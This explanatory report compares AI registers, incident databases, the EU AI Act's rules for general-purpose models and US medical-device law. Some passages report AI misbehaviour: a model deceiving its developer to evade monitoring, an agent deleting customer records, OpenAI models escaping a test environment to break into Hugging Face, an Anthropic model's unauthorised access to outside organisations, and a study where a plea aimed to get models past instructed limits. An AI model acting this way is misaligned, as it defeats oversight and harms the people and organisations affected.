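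When the government first combined the 2024 inventories, they contained more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies had marked 227 as affecting rights or safety. Comparing such a figure with a later count of high-impact uses, the single category that replaced those two labels, can mislead even if agencies apply the new test faithfully. Suppose agencies mark 100 uses as affecting rights and 60 as affecting safety, with 20 marked as both. There are 140 separate uses, but someone who adds the two counts gets 160. If the same 140 uses are later labelled high-impact, that person would report a fall although nothing has changed. The merged label also hides whether growth comes from uses that affect rights, such as benefit decisions, or uses that affect safety, such as machinery.

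The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had left out information or entered it inaccurately. In July 2025 it reported that the number of AI uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and the number involving generative AI from 32 to 282. Some of the overall increase may have come from agencies listing systems they already had, but the ninefold rise in generative AI uses is too large to be explained mostly by better reporting.

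### Five types of algorithm in China

China's register sorts services by function. Rules in force since March 2022 cover five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, search and filter, and schedule or make decisions. Companies file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes part of each filing. The published part gives the company, the product, the type of algorithm and a general description of its purpose and how it works.

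This reveals some systems that people rarely think of as AI products. For example, an algorithm that assigns orders to food couriers belongs under scheduling, so the public can see that it exists and who runs it. The entry does not include how many couriers crash while trying to meet the algorithm's deadlines. Companies must also submit a security assessment of their algorithm, but the regulator does not publish it.

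Whether a service has to file depends on whether it can influence public opinion or mobilise society, not on its functional type. This condition reflects the government's concern with online information. A bank's internal program for refusing loans would probably not meet it, even though the program makes decisions about people.

### One incident under several schemes

Registers and audits describe systems, whereas incident databases start from something that went wrong. What an incident database contains depends first on what it counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harm and near misses. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, as does the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers harms such as a death, serious damage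 to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

California's law on the most advanced models requires developers to report certain events even if no harm has occurred. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If the developer catches the model before it causes harm, the event can be reportable in California without being a serious incident under the EU definition.

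Once an event is in a database, editors can classify it by cause, by harm or by both. Suppose the coding agent from the payment software example deletes the shop's customer records while trying to fix the bug, and the shop loses a week's sales. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, which might produce the following codes.

| Scheme | What it records | Likely code for this incident |
|---|---|---|
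| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The system's goal, its technique and the technical cause | Writing code; a transformer (the usual design of language models); cause uncertain |
| CSET's AI Harm Framework | The kind of harm and whether it happened | Actual financial loss |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when | The AI; unintentional; after release |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven areas of risk, with 24 subdivisions | A failure of the AI system |

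These codes don't contradict each other, because they are used to answer different questions. Sidhu and colleagues therefore consider multiple taxonomies less of a problem than multiple legal definitions, which impose conflicting duties. This seems right as long as nobody counts each code as a separate event.

None of the coding schemes covers the whole AI Incident Database, which limits their use in practice. If editors had coded 300 of 1,000 incidents by harm and 200 by cause, each chosen at random, only about 60 would have both codes. A researcher studying the causes of financial losses would have to rely on whichever of those 60 involved such losses.

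Different organisations' categories may also match only roughly. Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, has mapped its list of risks to 18 outside frameworks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use leaks of personal data as an example. They find an exact match in four frameworks, a close match in two, and only a narrow match in the EU AI Act, in a provision about attacks on confidentiality. They still suggest that mapping the risk once supplies evidence for all seven. That claim is too broad, because a chatbot that reveals an address by accident has leaked personal data without anyone attacking it.

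None of the four codes for the deleted customer records identifies the system as an agent. A chatbot that gave a programmer bad advice about a database could receive almost the same codes, even though a person would have typed the command that deleted the data. Agent incidents can therefore appear in a database under financial loss or system failure, and anyone who wants to count them has to read the descriptions.

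Some newer schemes include more detail. The OECD's reporting framework covers a system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues' method for investigating agents requires logs of the agents' actions, because an investigator otherwise can't tell whether an agent misread its instructions or followed a malicious one hidden in a web page. Eticas has a separate category for agents, which makes cases involving them easier to find, but an editor then has to decide whether an agent that leaks an address belongs under agents or under privacy.

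If the same fault deletes records in 500 shops, a database could count one incident or 500, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question. Public databases also rely on news reports and submissions, so most harms have to attract attention before they can be included. The owner of a deleted database will easily notice the loss, but a hiring tool that slightly favours men may never produce an event that anyone could report.

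### Three causes of a missing record

A real risk may go unrecorded because no category covers it, because somebody avoided the category, or because nobody enforced the duty to record it, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The loan program outside China's filing rules is an example of a missing category. The bank breaks no rule by not filing, so stricter inspection would not produce a record. That would require a new or broader category.

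An employer can avoid an existing regulatory category by regrouping its hiring criteria to escape New York's weighting rule. This is the reverse of upcoding, in which hospitals choose a more serious code because it pays better. Regulators can respond by writing a definition that is harder to manipulate or by requiring those who claim an exemption to say so publicly. The EU requires providers to register systems they have exempted from the high-risk category. New York has no such requirement, so an employer who has considered the law and decided it doesn't apply looks the same as one who has never heard of it.

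An employer who commissions an audit of a covered tool and hides a bad result is already subject to the duty to publish and has ignored it, so a better definition would not help. The city would have to inspect employers who have posted nothing, or make the fine larger than the cost of publishing.

An outsider can sometimes distinguish these causes by reading the rules, as with the Chinese bank, but no outsider can in New York, where the cause depends on what happens inside each company. Inspecting a random sample of employers would show how common each cause is. Suppose inspectors visited 100 employers with no posted audit and found that 50 used no tool, 20 used one that the law was never meant to cover, 20 had arranged their criteria to stay outside the law, and 10 were breaking it. Perfect enforcement would then produce only 10 more audits, or 30 if the city also closed the loophole. If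 instead 2 employers were avoiding the law and 28 were breaking it, the city should spend its money on inspectors rather than change the definition.

An auditor can make a similar distinction within a single report. Eticas lists three ways personal data can leak from a system but has tests for only two. It keeps the third, leaks between customers, on the list as a blank entry, so a client can see that nobody has tested for it. If Eticas had dropped the entry, the client might have assumed there were no such leaks.

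## Do general-purpose models fall outside task categories?

A general-purpose AI model has no single task by which a regulator could classify it, but products built on it may still fall into a category. The EU therefore has one set of rules for the models, based on their capabilities, and another for products such as chatbots, based on how their providers describe them. A risk can fall outside both sets if weaker models also pose it and no provider intended the use that causes it.

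### What an evaluator has to know in advance

Suppose a bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will repay. The bank can hold back the records of 10,000 old loans, let the program predict each outcome, and compare the predictions with what happened. This evaluation has a target, repayment, and a scope, because the program will only ever process loan applications. Another evaluator with the same records can repeat the evaluation and get the same figures.

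In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models lack all three properties. A language model typically learns by predicting missing words, but people use it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble real work. They can't list everything people will ask of the model. The results also depend heavily on the instructions a business gives the model and on any further training.

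The loss of repeatability seems less complete than the other two. Two laboratories that put the same questions to the same version of a model, with the same settings, should get similar scores. But they can't assume those scores will hold for a business that gives the model different instructions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally target uses and their consequences. A model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and assesses loans raises different concerns in each role. A rule for the whole model can only address what those roles share, which is usually technical properties such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

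Technical definitions can also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

The argument about evaluation supports regulating uses as long as somebody has chosen a use. An employer that adopts a general-purpose model to rank applicants for nursing jobs can compare the model's rankings with those of experienced recruiters and check whether the model favours men. The chosen use gives the evaluation a target and a scope again. To make the evaluation repeatable, the employer has to record the model's version and instructions, and test again when either changes.

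The argument is weaker when nobody has declared a use. A manager who pastes 40 CVs into the chatbot she normally uses for email has turned it into a hiring tool, perhaps without noticing. A rule about hiring tools may cover her, but no regulator will know there is anything to inspect. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) starts from this problem of unknown uses and proposes that providers and deployers share duties to disclose and evaluate. It prioritizes gathering information about current harms over a fixed test before release.

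Wang and colleagues also accept rules aimed at the technology as a last resort. They set three conditions: rules about uses must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One of their examples is help with making biological weapons. This position is in some tension with their criticism of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. They objected that nobody can judge such harm without knowing how people will use the model.

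General-purpose models conflict with task categories less than they seem to, because evaluators can test a model for a particular dangerous use, such as helping a novice grow a dangerous virus. Naming the danger gives the evaluation a target it would otherwise lack, although testers still can't try every way of asking the model for help. The EU's rules for the most capable models rely on this approach.

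### Two classes of model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of systems. Unlike Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, the definition does not name any use. The Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

| Class | How a model enters it | Main duties of the provider |
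|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | It meets the definition; the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat more than 10²³ training operations as an indication for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | It has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, or the Commission designates it | Also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack |

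An operation here is a single step of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that the total used in training is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under the higher compute threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would come to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, so it would be presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities.

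The threshold is a fixed amount of training computation, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which change over time. A model that counted as advanced in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026 but will still be above the threshold. A newer model can also match the most advanced models with less computation.

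The Commission's power of designation covers that second case. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, such as its number of users. Until the Commission does, DeepSeek has only the lighter duties.

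### Four named risks

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks, but it does not list them. Independent experts wrote a list for the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess four named risks in every such model, as set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*:

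- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

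The Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Meta, for example, declined to sign it in 2025. A provider that does not sign is still legally required to assess systemic risks, but has not agreed to these four. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

For anything else, the signatory first has to compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and the concentration of power. The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

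A risk that qualifies gets much the same treatment as the four named risks, including scenarios, tests and an estimate of probability and severity. But for each named risk, the signatory must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

The four named risks therefore work like a list to which only the provider can add. This is better than a fixed list because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a report on how the provider identified its risks. An official can read why a company left out discrimination. But the company makes the first decision, and each risk it adds means more testing.

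### How discrimination left the list

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five compulsory risks. The draft explained that a model could pass its biases on to many products.

| Version of the Code | Where discrimination appears | What signatories would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | On the list of selected systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
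| Third draft, March 2025 | On an optional list | Consider it where reasonably foreseeable; assess it further only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final version, July 2025 | Among the examples of possible risks | Draw on it when compiling the list; assess it fully if they identify it as systemic |

The drafters argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, disputes this claim one law at a time. The Act's rules on discrimination mostly apply to high-risk systems, and a product such as a car insurer's pricing tool can use a very capable model without being high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at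 least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

CDT also argues that the Act's risk-management duty would miss bias that comes from the underlying model, because companies that build products on the model can't redesign it. This seems overstated, since a company selling a recruitment tool can remove names from CVs, test the rankings or switch to another model. It would still be wasteful for a thousand companies to look separately for a bias that the model's provider could have found once.

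The legal dispute is over how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers both to high-impact capabilities and to a model's reach. If a model wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified women, it will reject 200 when employers use it on 10,000 qualified women and 200,000 when they use it on 10 million. The model is no more capable in the second case. A test that counts only harms specific to advanced capabilities would exclude both cases, although the second looks systemic in any ordinary sense. The final Code mostly follows this narrow reading, since it treats a risk's link to capabilities as essential and its growth with the model's reach as only a contributing characteristic.

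CDT also makes an argument that works even on the narrow reading, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that some bias grows with a model's scale, but it doesn't quite establish that the bias is specific to the most advanced models, since smaller ones had it too.

The drafters had one good reason for their choice. As Wang and colleagues' argument implies, nobody can measure discrimination in hiring without a hiring process to test. That is a reason to require only limited steps from the model's provider, such as testing for common biases and warning the companies that build on the model. But it doesn't justify letting the provider decide whether discrimination needs to be assessed at all.

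Privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were also on the third draft's optional list. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected to how the draft treated the abuse material and the images. The 2026 amendment added a ban elsewhere in the Act on AI systems that generate either kind of material, effective December 2, 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No similar ban covers discrimination by a general-purpose model.

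Some critics thought the compulsory list was too long. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). It accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure. It argued that smaller developers could not prove they had properly assessed the other three risks, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

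In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Nobody has shown that OpenAI was unable to shut the models down, so this may not be loss of control in the Code's full sense, but the comparison with science fiction is now hard to defend. Hugging Face had asked for more evidence, which librarians call warrant, before the Code created a category. If the drafters had agreed, signatories could have treated loss of control as optional when the break-in happened. Discrimination had far more warrant in 2025, but the drafters took it off the list because they were sorting risks by their link to advanced capabilities, not by the amount of evidence.

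### When is a general chatbot high-risk?

The rules described so far apply to models. A chatbot that people can open and use is a general-purpose AI system, and like any other system it is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use in Annex III. This test is difficult to apply when a provider describes the chatbot's purpose as helping with anything.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system presented as broadly applicable is high-risk if its provider does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

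| How the provider presents its chatbot | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| For any task at work, with no limits | High-risk |
| For any task except hiring, but an advertisement shows a manager ranking applicants | High-risk |
| For any task except the Annex III uses, with clear exclusions in all its materials | Probably not high-risk |
| For writing advertisements only | Not high-risk |

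The third row is the disputed one, because the chatbot may still rank applicants if asked. BSA, a trade association of business software companies, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the draft guidelines would require a provider to prevent every high-risk use. In its view, no provider of a general-purpose system can do that, so the draft would turn a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses.

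In the blog post *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, defends the paragraph. On this view, providers can avoid high-risk classification by genuinely excluding high-risk uses. Abeldantas argues that companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs, so they can't plausibly claim to be unable to restrict the models.

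Both sides seem to read more into the paragraph than it contains. It concerns how a provider describes and promotes its system, and under it, any stated limits should be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". The paragraph does not require the chatbot to refuse. The comparison with bombs is also imperfect, because a request to rank job applicants can look much like ordinary office work. "Put these ten people in order of nursing experience" could come from a recruiter or from someone planning a hospital rota.

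BSA made a more useful request in its July response to the consultation, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asked for examples of contracts and product documents that would limit high-risk uses consistently enough. Such examples could also settle whether a provider that excludes hiring must act when it learns that customers are ignoring the exclusion. CDT's European office also wants clearer interpretations of key provisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

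### Provider or user?

Another reading holds whoever chooses the use responsible. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by choosing a specific use. If that use is high-risk, the user may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. BSA agrees, and treats any high-risk use a customer makes of a general-purpose system as a change of purpose.

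The Act gives this reading some support. Article 25 expressly covers anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some of these systems to stay outside the high-risk category. But the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider, not the user, intends. If a provider advertises a chatbot for ranking job applicants, an employer who then uses it that way has not changed its purpose.

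The two rules can therefore coexist. Paragraph 12 would apply to providers that market a system for every purpose, and Article 25 to customers that ignore a clear exclusion. They would rarely apply to the same act, because Article 25's rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the chatbot is high-risk from the start, the employer is an ordinary deployer, with lighter duties than a provider.

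What regulators can see depends on whether a chatbot's company or the employers who use it are responsible. Suppose 2,000 employers use the same chatbot to rank applicants. If the company is responsible, the EU database will contain one entry covering hiring, credit, education and everything else the chatbot might do. Officials will know that the system exists but not that employers rely on it. If the employers are responsible, there should be 2,000 entries, each for a specific use. But if only one employer in 20 realises that it has become a provider, there will be 100. Each of those employers will also have to document a system that it didn't build and can't inspect.

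Most companies would presumably avoid a single entry covering every use. A provider must show that a high-risk system is accurate enough for its purpose. For a chatbot intended for every Annex III use, that would mean testing it on job applications, exam papers, asylum claims and much else. Excluding those uses is far cheaper. Paragraph 12 may therefore lead to many more exclusions than registrations, while some customers continue the excluded uses. The paragraph would reveal more if it also required providers that exclude a use to check how often customers ignore the exclusion.

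The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Nobody can enforce paragraph 12 yet, because the rules for Annex III uses do not start until December 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting access to them and fining their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a recall in extreme cases, as a Commission spokesman pointed out on September 11 when asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

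The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests these two companies received to the break-in at Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

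Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. These subjects fit risks named in the Code, especially cyber offence and loss of control. She did not mention discrimination. The requests are not public, so they may contain questions about it, but two break-ins would have drawn attention to security first.

Official channels did not produce the first record of the Hugging Face break-in, even though it involved a named risk. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents. One difficulty may be that many of its duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Signatories of the Code, however, agree to assess risks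 during development too.

The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool for the public and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. A company that finds a bias in a model could use that channel to report that the provider's documentation was inadequate, even if the provider never identified discrimination as a systemic risk. Oversight of high-risk products will depend much more on national authorities, which are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, though this was due in August 2025.

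## What happens when a general chatbot performs a regulated medical task?

American law has sorted medical devices by their intended use since 1976, so it can be used to test how well that approach works for a product sold for no particular purpose. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI. None relied on a large language model, although many people were already asking language models about their symptoms.

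### How software becomes a medical device

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or for certain other purposes. The FDA can infer that intention from the product's design and how it is sold, as well as from what the maker says. A program that searches chest scans for blood clots is a device, but an ordinary photo viewer does not become one when a doctor opens a scan in it.

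Each device belongs to one of three risk classes. Most makers of class I devices, such as elastic bandages, can start selling without a review, but they must still register and report serious problems. Most AI software is in class II and gets to market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Class III devices are the riskiest and need full approval, often with clinical trials. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo, which creates a category for it.

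A three-letter product code then identifies the kind of device. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* mentions nine new products under QAS, the code for software that triages medical scans and notifies a specialist. The code determines which rules a product must meet. Problem reports also include the code, so officials can count the reports about all QAS products together.

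Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. About three-quarters were for radiology, and 1,553 came through the 510(k) procedure. None used generative AI, which a health department spokesperson confirmed to the trade publication MedTech Dive the same month. The FDA cautions on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, so the total is a minimum.

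A place on the list is also limited evidence that a device helps patients. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports a study that found 1,357 AI devices on the register up to December 2025. Makers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health. A 510(k) applicant needs to match an older device, which may never have been tested for this either.

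### Software for doctors and software for patients

Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device in 2016. One exclusion covers decision support for health professionals, and the FDA explained how it reads the four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. Software escapes only if it meets all of them:

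1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors discuss, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

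A program that offers a doctor several treatments for asthma, with the guidelines behind them, can meet all four criteria for software that is not a medical device. A program that uses reported heart readings and blood tests to warn of a possible heart attack is a device. The FDA reasons that a doctor in an emergency has no time to check the basis for the software's advice, and that people rely more on automated advice when they are hurried.

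The 2026 version of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still regards such software as a device, but it will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception can cover a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency kept its overall approach.

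According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the FDA expects neither an application nor a registration when it chooses not to enforce its requirements. A program can therefore be a medical device in law and still be absent from the official list of devices, so people who rely on that list can miss it.

Software for patients gets no such exclusion. The FDA holds that software functions that support or give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. This is sensible, since patients are less able than doctors to spot bad advice. A chatbot sold to help people work out what is causing their chest pain would therefore be a device, whatever sources it cited.

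A separate exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA goes further in *General Wellness* (2026), saying it does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or whether their makers register them or report injuries. In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to an over-the-counter glucose sensor to give personal wellness advice, and told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no submission.

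The FDA's wellness policy works badly for chest pain. A wellness product that measures the body may suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or prompt a specific medical action. The most useful reply a chatbot could give, "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance," does both and would count against its wellness status, while "you may wish to speak to a professional" would not. The FDA presumably wrote these limits with watches and sensors in mind, since it accepts some references to disease elsewhere in the same document, such as coaching for people with migraine.

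A general chatbot doesn't need either exclusion if its maker never intended it for medicine in the first place.

### Telling a model to stay out of the category

A hospital might hope to keep a general model within the decision-support exclusion by giving it the rules. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. The details below are from the 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

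The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. It could support a professional's decisions but not replace or direct their judgement, and a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency. They first asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea that included the words "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each request.

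| Request | Device-like answers, GPT-4 | Device-like answers, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| The intern's plea | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Llama-3's clean record on preventive care slightly overstates its compliance, because in four cases it began to give device-like advice before an apology replaced it. The researchers meant the plea as a way to get around the rules, but it produced fewer violations than the plain emergency request, so the emergency alone seems to have been enough to produce them.

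Breaking the rules was often right. In every scenario, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services, and a tool that withheld this advice from a frightened intern would be worse. But the preprint describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, and either this judgement or its own table must be wrong. The table shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

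In the experiment, an instruction alone didn't keep these two models within a legal category. This does not show that the models were devices, because device status depends on intended use, not output. The models would probably meet the device criteria if companies marketed them for clinical decisions, according to *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at Weissman's university.

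Both models are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with late-2026 models, which may follow such instructions more faithfully. The closest later evidence is a preprint on medical disclaimers, described by EMARKETER, a market research firm. Researchers put medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26% to 1%. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. The loss of disclaimers from chatbot answers matters if a company argues that its chatbot falls outside device law because the company tells people not to use it for medical decisions.

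### One question about chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has an undiagnosed blood clot in her lungs. She has had a tight chest and shortness of breath since the morning, and wants to know whether her symptoms are serious.

A hospital doctor orders a scan for a patient, and a QAS program checks it for clots. The program can only move the scan up the radiologist's list, not answer questions in words. Its maker had to give the FDA evidence of how accurately it finds clots. If it misses the patient's clot and she dies after a delay, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the maker once it has reason to think the software contributed. The maker must report too, generally within 30 days, and the reports go into a public FDA database. The weak point is that the hospital has to suspect the software, and a radiologist who reaches the scan late may never learn that the program should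 have flagged it.

If she types the question into a general chatbot instead, it may tell her that she has probably strained a muscle. The FDA has not reviewed the chatbot because, MedTech Dive reports, commercial chatbots are currently outside its remit. The company may have tested its model on medical questions, but device law did not require it to, and does not require it to file a report if she dies. Her family could fill in the FDA's public form for product problems, but the agency would have no registered device to link the complaint to.

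Her third option is a chatbot sold for health questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, which would make it an unregulated medical device. On their reading, OpenAI would already have to report her death to the FDA, but the agency has not treated the product as a medical device.

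| | Scan triage program | General chatbot | Consumer health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review before sale | FDA | None | None |
| What the maker must report | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | Nothing under device law | The same as for the triage program if it is legally a device; nothing in practice |
| Where the report goes | FDA's public database | Nowhere, unless somebody volunteers one | Nowhere, unless somebody volunteers one |

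Of the three programs, the triage program has the narrowest task and a radiologist backing it up, yet it leaves the most complete record. The two chatbots leave almost no record, even though they speak directly to patients, so counting FDA reports would make the triage program look the most dangerous.

### The European version

Like the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation starts from the maker's stated purpose. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Under the original 2017 text, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa and needs an outside assessment. If a decision based on it could cause death, it belongs in class III, the highest. A chest-pain adviser sold to doctors would probably be in class III, and its maker would have to report serious incidents to a national authority.

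A general chatbot with no medical purpose would be outside these rules too. Its provider might still have to report the woman's death to the EU's AI Office as a serious incident if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. US device law has no such second reporting channel.

The Regulation requires makers who want European certification to define and estimate the risks of a medical product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities conflict with this approach. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that European and British rules also call for makers to validate each update. A firm that builds on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes.

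### Should actual use count?

The argument for counting actual use is that harm depends on how people use a product. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, cite documented harms, including suicides, among people who used language models for mental health support. They argue that a model that behaves like a therapist should be regulated as a medical product. In 2025, an expert told an FDA committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. A company that knows this would have difficulty arguing that such use was unexpected.

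It is less clear how much medical use should be enough to regulate a chatbot. Suppose 2% of a general chatbot's 500 million users ask about symptoms, while a small symptom checker has 200,000 users who ask about nothing else. A rule based on the share of medical use would cover only the symptom checker, though the chatbot gives medical advice to 50 times as many people. A rule based on the number of people asking about symptoms would cover the chatbot, but probably search engines too.

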